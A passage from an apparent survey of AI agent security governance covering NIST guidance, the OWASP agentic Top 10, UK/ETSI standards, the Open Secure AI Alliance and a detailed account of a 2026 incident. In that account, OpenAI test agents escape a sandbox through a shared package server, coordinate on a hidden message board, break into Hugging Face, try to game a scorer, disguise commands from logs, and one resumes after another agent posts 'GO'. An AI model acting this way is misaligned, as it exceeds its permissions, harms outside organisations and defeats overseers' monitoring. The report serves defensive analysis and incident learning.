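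In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing a project to demonstrate these methods. The center listed OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP among the technologies it might use, and asked how to log an agent's actions and reduce the harm from prompt injection. Comments closed on 2 April. The ten tenets NIST published in October state principles for the same problem, but an organisation still has to decide how to configure its own login system.

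### Control overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, including least privilege, event logging and the protection of network boundaries. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. For an agent, an overlay might apply least privilege by requiring a separate credential for each tool.

In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify), single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. In January 2026, it released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. The two overlays on agents were still only proposals then.

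The table gives the main publications and their standing.

| NIST's work | What it published | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Questions, January 2026 | Comment period over; the answers feed later guidance |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme, February 2026 | Continuing; sets no requirements itself |
| Agent identity | Concept paper, February 2026; ten tenets, October 2026 | The paper is a proposal for comment; the tenets are principles |
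| Control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025; outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Both are drafts, and neither is a usable overlay for agents |
| Monitoring after release | NIST AI 800-4, 2026 | A finished report on current practice and its problems |
| Agent incidents | Ten practices, October 2026 | Voluntary guidance issued with two security agencies |

Slow publication is a drawback in a field where harnesses change every few weeks, but a detailed overlay written in early 2025 would have missed much of what researchers later learned about MCP servers and skills. NIST has published general principles first, which go out of date more slowly but leave most of the engineering to the reader.

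### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP partly fills this gap with a shorter document that a development team can use immediately. It is known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications, first published in 2003. In December 2025, its Generative AI project published a similar list for agents.

More than 100 people contributed to the agent list, including researchers and employees of security companies. The volunteers first published a longer catalogue of threats in February 2025, then grouped the threats, collected real incidents and had outside experts review the result. Some contributors work for companies that sell protection against the listed risks, so they have a commercial interest in the list, though they also see many attacks.

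OWASP's web list has a stronger statistical basis than its agent list. For the web list's 2021 edition, OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from test data on more than 500,000 applications and the other two from a survey of practitioners. No comparable data exist for agents, so the ten entries on the agent list reflect informed opinion about what matters, and their order is weak evidence of how often each problem occurs.

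Suppose a dental practice has an agent that reads patients' emails, books or moves appointments in a calendar, and sends replies. The agent keeps notes on patients' preferences and can't run code. The table shows how OWASP's entries apply to this agent.

| OWASP entry | What it could mean for the dental agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An email tells the agent to send its author other patients' appointment details |
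| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses its permitted calendar tool to cancel a whole day's appointments |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent has the practice manager's login, which also opens medical records |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to the calendar connector adds malicious instructions |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Unlikely without a code tool, unless a connector can run commands |
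| 6. Memory and context poisoning | An email plants a false note about a patient, which affects later replies |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Not relevant until another agent, such as an insurer's, sends requests |
| 8. Cascading failures | One wrong closing date makes the agent move hundreds of appointments |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | The receptionist approves a change because the agent's explanation sounds plausible |
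| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its task and keeps rebooking patients who have cancelled |

The exercise takes perhaps an afternoon and reveals faults. The third entry shows that the agent needs its own login, limited to the calendar. The second and eighth suggest a cap on the number of appointments it can change without a person's approval. OWASP also advises "least agency", or giving an agent no more independence than its task requires. For example, the dental agent could propose cancellations and let the receptionist make them.

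The practice can't use the checklist to estimate how likely an attack is to work. Two agents could each get a tick beside the first entry for having a filter against planted text and a model trained to ignore it. But in the 13-model competition, attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others. The practice would have to test its own agent, preferably with attacks written for that agent.

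Counting ticks doesn't help either, because an agent that fails only the third entry may expose every medical record, while one that fails the seventh and tenth may do little harm if it can read only a public timetable. Another practice might also tick a box after reading a supplier's brochure, since OWASP doesn't inspect products against the list. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy grades the strength of each protection, but it covers only containment.

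Because OWASP's list covers each risk in a separate entry, a team using it can also miss dangerous combinations like the one in ChatGPT Agent. The team should therefore ask what an attacker could do with two of the risks at once. For example, a planted email is much more dangerous if the agent also has the manager's login.

### Other catalogues and coalitions

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS groups these methods by the attacker's aim, such as gaining access or stealing data, which makes it more useful than OWASP's list for planning a test or describing an incident.

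The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group founded in 2024 by companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It publishes technical guidance, including advice on securing MCP.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers MAESTRO, a method for finding threats in each layer of an agent system. It also offers a set of 243 control objectives for AI, which are more useful to auditors than to the dental practice.

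These projects overlap, so a large company may have to map one set of controls to three others. The overlap has some value, because programmers, investigators and auditors need different kinds of detail. But a supplier can abuse it by choosing the least demanding document and advertising compliance with that one.

### The UK's statement and the ETSI standard

British policy combines a general security standard with newer work on the most advanced AI. On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks leading developers most urgently need and how it plans to develop them with industry. The post addresses a few developers, whereas NIST's guidance and OWASP's list are also for the many organisations that use agents.

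AISI's own experiments and mistakes give it good reason to treat best practice as unfinished. In April, it described running OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, and without leaving the sandbox, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Later in the year, during a routine evaluation, AISI's agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October, AISI reported changes to its testing environment and said that work remained.

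AISI's testing also depends on access that other governments can restrict. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 12 October, the British AI minister said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If AISI lost access again, it would have less evidence for its advice.

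The UK's more general work became a European standard. In early 2025, the government published a voluntary code on AI security with 13 principles. *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice for Companies Developing AI* (Jackson, 2025) lists them with examples. Under the code, organisations should assess risks before building a system, restrict access to models, keep an inventory of components and analyse logs for anomalies. Developers who share parts of a model should publish cryptographic fingerprints of those parts.

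The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025. It then revised the specification as a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. A European Standard has higher status because national standards organisations across Europe have to approve it and adopt it as their own. EN 304 223 keeps the 13 principles and arranges them by stage of a system's life, from design to disposal.

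ETSI marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Under one requirement, an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and someone must assess the risk of granting them. An assessor could use this to object to the dental agent's manager login. OWASP's third entry also describes this fault, but only as a risk to consider.

ETSI's standard has to cover medical image classifiers as well as coding agents, so much of its wording is general. An assessor can use it to check whether an organisation tests its system and keeps logs, but needs other guidance to decide whether an agent's tokens should last ten minutes or ten days. OWASP's list and NIST's identity work are therefore useful alongside the standard, even though neither has its formal status.

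### Which texts bind anyone

A developer can ignore OWASP's list, AISI's statement and NIST's tenets without breaking a law. Even EN 304 223 is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, and it is not one of the harmonised standards that would help companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The testing agreements behind much of the guidance are also voluntary.

NIST's control overlays could have the most direct legal effect, at least within the US government. Federal agencies must protect most of their information systems with controls from SP 800-53, as must many of their contractors. An agency could use an overlay to decide which controls its AI agents need and then require its suppliers to meet them, though the overlay itself would not be a new law. Overlays would be voluntary for private companies with no government customers.

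The UK may make part of its guidance mandatory. In October 2026, the government said it would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament, to deal with AI-driven attacks and loss of control. The plans include identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses, and properly reviewing serious AI incidents. The government also asked the NCSC and AISI to help develop ways to contain agents during an incident. Many details, including who would have to report, were still undecided.

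## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI describes the event in its technical report as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

### The evaluation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target software protects. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those may be impossible.

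Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers get. In its products, classifiers block dangerous hacking requests, a system prompt includes an instruction to stay within the task, and a second model can review risky actions in Codex. The evaluation had none of these, and OpenAI had also made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the unauthorised activity.

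The break-in is therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT or Codex customers would see such behaviour. OpenAI's later test with its production harness and prompt supports this conclusion, although the company's technical report identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. The evaluation is more informative about attackers who run open-weight models, because they can leave out the same protections.

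### From the package service to Hugging Face

The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own network to supply software packages. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch those packages, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them send their own requests through it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
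|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training runs, agents leave each other notes in Artifactory and later use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop. |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload Artifactory. OpenAI discovers that they have administrator control of it, rebuilds it and resumes its hacking evaluations. |
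| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers, gain administrator-level access and copy private data. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. OpenAI begins to stop the evaluation and connects it to Hugging Face. |
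| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. |

Hugging Face dates the start of the campaign to 9 July because it counts the preparations. Before attacking, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet and used it as a base. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, explains that Modal's own platform was not breached.

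The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after they were first able to run code on a Hugging Face worker (a program that processes datasets). They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

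Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model that sorts security signals. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and called in law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack had spread during a weekend, so weekend cover was probably weak.

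OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did so three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, and only because the agents had attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already seen the same account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

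### The message board

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour: two from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the message board.

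Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for a way to fake a legitimate solution. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not help them.

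Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". It treated the other agent's message as permission, much as happens in an indirect prompt injection. Others refused and left the board.

The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

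### Isolation and credentials

OpenAI had assumed that a sandbox without direct internet access was isolated. But the sandbox could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet, so a flaw in Artifactory opened a way out. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Claude Cowork's approved address.

The agents were also supposed to be isolated from each other, but they all used the same Artifactory and could see traces of what other agents had fetched. After OpenAI's rebuild wiped the first message board, they made a new one by writing messages into folder names. They did not need to exploit a software flaw, because Artifactory was not designed to isolate its users.

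OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network limits at the sandbox and a separate set around the wider group of servers. If an agent breaks through one layer, the other should still hold. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the remaining shared services. This matters as much, because an agent could escape through a service that both layers permit.

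Credentials made the damage worse at both companies. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one Artifactory credential, and agents used a flaw to gain administrator access with it. OpenAI withdrew the shared credential in early July, but some functions still worked without a credential. At Hugging Face, a worker that processed strangers' datasets also held production credentials, so control of the worker gave access to other systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials, which are also standard defenses against human attackers.

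### Monitoring and shutdown

OpenAI's alerts worked better than its response to them. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into other parts of the network, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue. The people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

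OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its searches after learning what to look for. An alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run.

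The agents also tried to hide their activity. In roughly 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made it look at least once as though it had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if the log accurately recorded a command that the agent had rigged to do something else. Investigators therefore also need records from outside the agent's environment, such as network records.

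The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but OpenAI did not begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model and related models, but on 29 July it found another version still in use.

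OpenAI has since introduced a stricter rule for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evaluations. In August, OpenAI was still building the tools to stop evaluations quickly across the company, and automatic shutdown remained a goal.

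Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed their environment during the research model's training and had sometimes been rewarded for it. It now wants to reward models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible. The outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's planned fixes, so the evidence that the fixes work comes from OpenAI.

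### GLM-5.2 and the blocked requests

After finding the intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done. It reported more than 17,000 recorded actions in its first disclosure and about 17,600 in its later reconstruction. Most of the actions failed, but investigators still had to separate those from the ones that did damage.

Hugging Face first sent the material to leading closed models through their developers' commercial services. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini, and they refused a large part of the work.

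Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Analysis agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the attacking agents' encrypted material. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. It has published no comparison with another model or with human analysts, so the time saved is its own estimate.

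Running the model locally also kept the logs, and the credentials in them, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. But it adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that its monitoring system detected the attack. It did not name the model inside that system, and it mentioned GLM-5.2 only for the analysis that followed. However, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and Fortune (2026) both wrote that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack.

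### The inference from one investigation

The case is good evidence that a defender can benefit from a capable model under its own control. Hugging Face had an urgent, legitimate task that commercial services largely refused, and it used GLM-5.2 to do the work. Without such a model, a company in the same position would have lost time while an attacker might still have been active.

The incident is much weaker evidence about whether releasing weights makes the world safer overall. That question requires comparing how much open weights help defenders with how much they help attackers, and this incident provides no such comparison. The attacking agents ran on closed models inside the company that built them. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it did not refuse to work with attack material, which could also help a criminal.

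Hugging Face could perhaps have analysed the logs without GLM-5.2 if it had already had vetted access to a closed model, although nobody has tested this. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, but OpenAI added Hugging Face only after the break-in.

Vetted access also has drawbacks. The defender has to apply before the emergency and send its logs to another company, which may be unacceptable if the logs contain live credentials. In this case, using OpenAI's service would have meant sending the evidence to the company whose agents had carried out the attack, before either company knew those agents were responsible. But a local model also needs preparation, and a small organisation may not have the hardware or staff to run one as capable as GLM-5.2.

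### The event in the open-weights debate

Supporters of open models quickly used the story to argue their case. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's first statement that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively", with broad access for every defender. His company hosts open models, so it has a commercial interest in that view. Soni and Singh note that GLM-5.2's developer also benefited, because the endorsement added to the model's growing popularity.

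David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, used the event to argue that American developers should not block their models from doing tasks that Chinese models will do. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. He cited a developer's claim that the open-weight Kimi K3 had fixed 15 serious security bugs after closed models refused. That is one user's account of one project, and it does not show what attackers can do with the same model.

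Some analysts who favour restrictions, however, told Soni and Singh that the incident was no reason to loosen American safeguards. OpenAI warned that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as those in the attack. OpenAI locked away the weights of its research model after the attack, but the developer of an open model couldn't do that.

Keeping the weights private did not prevent this attack, however, because OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards and failed to contain the agents. Schneier, a security researcher, argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He also asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious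 intent, but that doesn't settle who should be liable for an agent's unauthorised actions.

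## The Open Secure AI Alliance: setting norms through open tools

NVIDIA announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The members, most of them companies, plan to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. The alliance can't make anyone use these tools, but their default settings could become de facto security norms if the tools are widely adopted.

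NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that, in addition to closed models, defenders need models and harnesses they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Its main example is Hugging Face's use of the open-weight GLM-5.2 when closed services refused to analyse an attack. NVIDIA writes that the model also helped "contain the intrusion", a stronger claim than Hugging Face made in its disclosure.

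The Open Secure AI Alliance wants to secure the whole agent, which *AI security has to be built in the open* divides into seven layers. The harness can only request an action. Separate layers check the request against rules and approvals, then allow, narrow or block the action at the system it would affect. This puts enforcement outside both the model and the harness, which is stricter than the design of most coding agents.

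### Members and absentees

The alliance had 37 members at launch, including NVIDIA, according to the Linux Foundation's list from that day. Some news reports gave lower figures, such as the 27 in Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*. By 4 August, NVIDIA counted more than 120. On 25 October, its announcement named 122 "inaugural partners", although most had joined after the launch. That list was probably incomplete, because it left out GitLab, which had announced its membership six days earlier in *Building AI security in the open* (2026).

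The alliance's members include Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and IBM, along with many companies that sell security products. OpenClaw and NEAR AI, which makes IronClaw, are also members. Some members, including Mistral, SpaceXAI and Reflection AI, develop their own models.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the October list. Neither were Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which make some of the most popular open-weight models. The alliance's main example of an open model helping a defender therefore involves a non-member's model.

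The American companies absent from the alliance do take part in related work. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, an effort to fix vulnerabilities in important open-source software, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its participants. Akrites gives people who find a flaw one confidential place to report it, so that several teams don't write conflicting fixes. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites can take over its maintenance. The alliance says its own work builds on Akrites.

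The Linux Foundation was a member from the start and became the alliance's host on 2 September. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation wanted to give competing companies a neutral place to work together. The foundation also vets organisations that apply to join.

### NOOA

NVIDIA's own new contribution at launch was NOOA (NVIDIA Labs Object-Oriented Agents), a research harness whose code is on GitHub. A programmer using NOOA writes an agent as a Python class, which is a template that groups data with the functions that work on it. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* explains what each part of the class does:

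- **Methods**, the functions in the class, define what the agent can do.
- **Fields** hold its state, such as the results of earlier steps.
- **Docstrings**, the descriptions that programmers attach to code, provide the prompts.
- **Type annotations**, which specify the kind of value a method takes or returns, act as contracts.

For example, an agent that sorts bug reports could have a method that takes the text of one report and must return "urgent", "routine" or "duplicate". The docstring would contain the model's instructions for choosing. A programmer could run this method on 50 old reports and compare the answers with the correct ones, without starting the rest of the agent. If a colleague later edited the prompt, the programmer could review the change in the project's version history and repeat the test.

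The contracts have the same limitation as the required result types in LACUNA. If planted text causes the model to label an urgent report "routine", that is still a permitted answer. Passing a test is also weaker evidence than it is for ordinary code, because a model may answer differently next time.

NOOA organises an agent's code but doesn't restrict which files or network addresses that code can reach, so the operator still needs a sandbox such as OpenShell. NOOA is also a research preview rather than a finished product.

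### Released code and unfinished work

The alliance has a collection of projects from individual members. At launch, it had announced no integrated platform, reference architecture or release schedule, according to Campus Technology. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes many of the projects, but lists published code alongside work that members have only started. The table separates the two, using NVIDIA's descriptions.

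| Area | Released | In development, planned or not clearly public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | SPIFFE, to which HPE contributes; Amazon's Cedar; Palo Alto Networks' Agent Guard and Agent Watch; Red Hat's asago | Okta's reference implementations for agent identity |
| Harnesses | NOOA; Amazon's Strands Agents; SpaceXAI's Grok Build | LangChain's features for recovering interrupted work |
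| Confinement | OpenShell; Cisco's DefenseClaw | None listed |
| Finding weaknesses | Microsoft's PyRIT and RAMPART; NVIDIA's Garak; Capital One's VulnHunter | Microsoft's MDASH; Wiz's Atlas |
| Models and their files | NVIDIA's Nemotron; Mistral's Shieldstral; Safetensors | The weights of SpaceXAI's Grok models; CrowdStrike's security version of Nemotron |
| Monitoring | Perplexity's Numbat; parts of Uber's ADR | None listed |

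IBM and Red Hat also offer Lightwell, which supplies digitally signed patches for open-source libraries. Some customers can use it to patch the library version they already run, without a full upgrade.

Several of these projects, including SPIFFE and Safetensors, are older than the alliance, so their presence doesn't show that it is producing new code. Some are useful anyway. Cedar is a language for writing access rules that software enforces exactly as written. A company could use it to let an agent read invoices but not pay them, regardless of the model's output. Red Hat designed asago to connect requirements in documents such as NIST's and OWASP's to limits on a running agent, and to record which control corresponds to each clause. Someone still has to translate a general clause into a precise limit, and a mistake there would put the wrong limit on the agent.

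Uber's ADR has the best evidence of large-scale use. It reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt to the result, and NVIDIA reports that it handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. These figures don't measure how many attacks it catches.

NVIDIA exaggerates the value of its signed agent skills. It scans each skill for risks, signs it and publishes a description, and concludes that "defenders know exactly what an agent skill does". But defenders can't use a signature or a scan to predict everything a model will do with the instructions, as is also true of OpenClaw's skills.

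The collection may still produce a common design around NVIDIA's OpenShell. Cisco's DefenseClaw runs on it, and Okta is building its identity examples for agents in OpenShell sandboxes. If other members do the same, OpenShell's policy format could become a norm without any standards body adopting it.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August, the Linux Foundation published a draft of the alliance's proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for comment. SAFE would collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

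In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that software companies' existing procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities don't suit agents, because there is no patch to issue when a model finds and uses access it should not have had. This is not always true, since OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that engineers could repair. But other companies would not learn from a patch for those flaws that the agents had used folder names to leave each other messages.

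Under the draft, members would include model developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, researchers, operators of critical infrastructure and government bodies. They would report incidents and certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A member would therefore have to report an attack on a real system even if its agent treated the system as a simulation. In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar case in which three of its models attacked real targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

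Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of any credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on repairs |

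The member would also preserve evidence, including prompts, tool calls, settings, credentials, approvals and the versions of the model and its safeguards. An investigator could use these records to establish which permissions an agent had when it caused damage. The laws that Gertler and colleagues reviewed don't ensure that investigators can do this.

The first report stays confidential, and the public one is subject to "security, legal and investigative constraints". SAFE could turn its findings into tests, detection rules and recommended settings for anyone to use. For instance, after an agent reached real systems by accident, SAFE might recommend blocking all outbound connections by default and automatically stopping any agent whose permitted targets are unclear.

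The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) calls for independent governance in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. It compares SAFE with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of aviation safety problems. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), from a software vendor's newsletter, identifies major parts of the aviation system that SAFE lacks. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, receives the reports and removes the reporters' identities. The aviation regulator waives fines for accidental violations that people report within ten days. In August, SAFE had no independent recipient for reports, no working procedure for removing names and no legal protection for companies that disclose.

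The alliance could fix the first two problems but not the third, because an industry group can't waive government penalties or stop a lawsuit. The aviation waiver also excludes accidents and crimes, so even a close copy would give less protection to companies whose agents cause real damage than to those that report near misses.

SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the alliance's website listed it as the current request for comments.

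### A near miss under the draft rules

In this invented case, a company called Larkfield tests a coding agent in an environment that its cloud provider has promised to keep off the internet. An update by the provider accidentally opens a connection. On Monday, the agent finds an old password in a file and tries to log in to a real medical laboratory's server, which it assumes is part of the test. The login fails because the password has expired, and Larkfield's staff notice the attempt that afternoon.

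The agent's mistaken assumption doesn't excuse Larkfield from reporting. If this is one of the near misses the draft covers, Larkfield tells the laboratory at once and saves the agent's prompts, tool calls and network records. The 72-hour notice doesn't apply, because nobody's data was exposed. Larkfield's confidential report is due by Friday.

Under the draft, SAFE's reviewers then consider whether a cloud, evaluation, data or tooling partner undermined a protection the member relied on. In this case, the provider's update did. If two other members have reported similar failures, SAFE might publish a test that tries to reach the internet from inside a sandbox and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Other customers of the same provider could run the test the same day, without knowing which companies had reported the problem.

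Larkfield might decide at the 30-day deadline that a public report isn't appropriate, since the login failed and its lawyers are negotiating with the provider. It might also have stayed silent from the start. The laboratory's staff would probably not notice one failed login, and a report could bring Larkfield a lawsuit or the loss of a customer. Krell expects near misses to be SAFE's most valuable material because companies never publish them, but that also means outsiders would rarely know when a member had failed to report one. In *flight recorders without immunity*, TinyFish doubts that companies will disclose much until the incentive to stay silent changes.

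### The July letter and the appeal to policymakers

The alliance grew out of a campaign against restrictions on open-weight models. In the week before the launch, the Linux Foundation, Cisco, Dell, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others signed an open letter urging governments to respond to the risks of open weights by strengthening the open ecosystem rather than prohibiting them. Tech.eu reports that more than 200 technology companies signed, including, according to TechCrunch, OpenAI and Google. Three of the four large American developers missing from the alliance therefore supported the letter.

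The Linux Foundation makes an economic argument for open weights, saying they let a university or small company use an advanced model without training one, make suppliers compete and keep customers from becoming dependent on one provider. It also asks policymakers not to treat all distillation (training one model on another's output) as theft.

In its announcement, NVIDIA similarly asks regulators to treat open models, harnesses and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and to avoid blanket restrictions on the most capable open systems. The immediate target was a wide ban on Chinese open models that the Trump administration was reportedly considering. NVIDIA also wants governments and companies to pay for shared datasets, attack simulators and testing tools.

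This appeal treats models and tools as one policy question, although a government could restrict the release of some weights and leave Cedar, OpenShell and every other open tool alone. Being able to inspect a harness is a good reason to publish it, but has little bearing on whether to publish a model that is good at hacking. To justify publishing such a model, the alliance mainly argues that attackers will obtain powerful AI anyway and defenders need to keep up. NVIDIA acknowledges that people can misuse open models and replies, correctly, that closed ones carry risks too. But this doesn't answer the objection that a developer can withdraw a closed model and can't recall released weights.

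### Commercial interests and criticism

NVIDIA sells the processors on which most companies would run an open model. It also supplies developers of closed models, so it doesn't need open models to outcompete closed ones. But a company that runs its own model has to buy or rent hardware, and NVIDIA could lose some of that business if popular open models were banned. Many other members sell security products that work with the free tools. These interests are a reason to treat the alliance's policy claims with caution, but they matter less for the code, which outsiders can examine.

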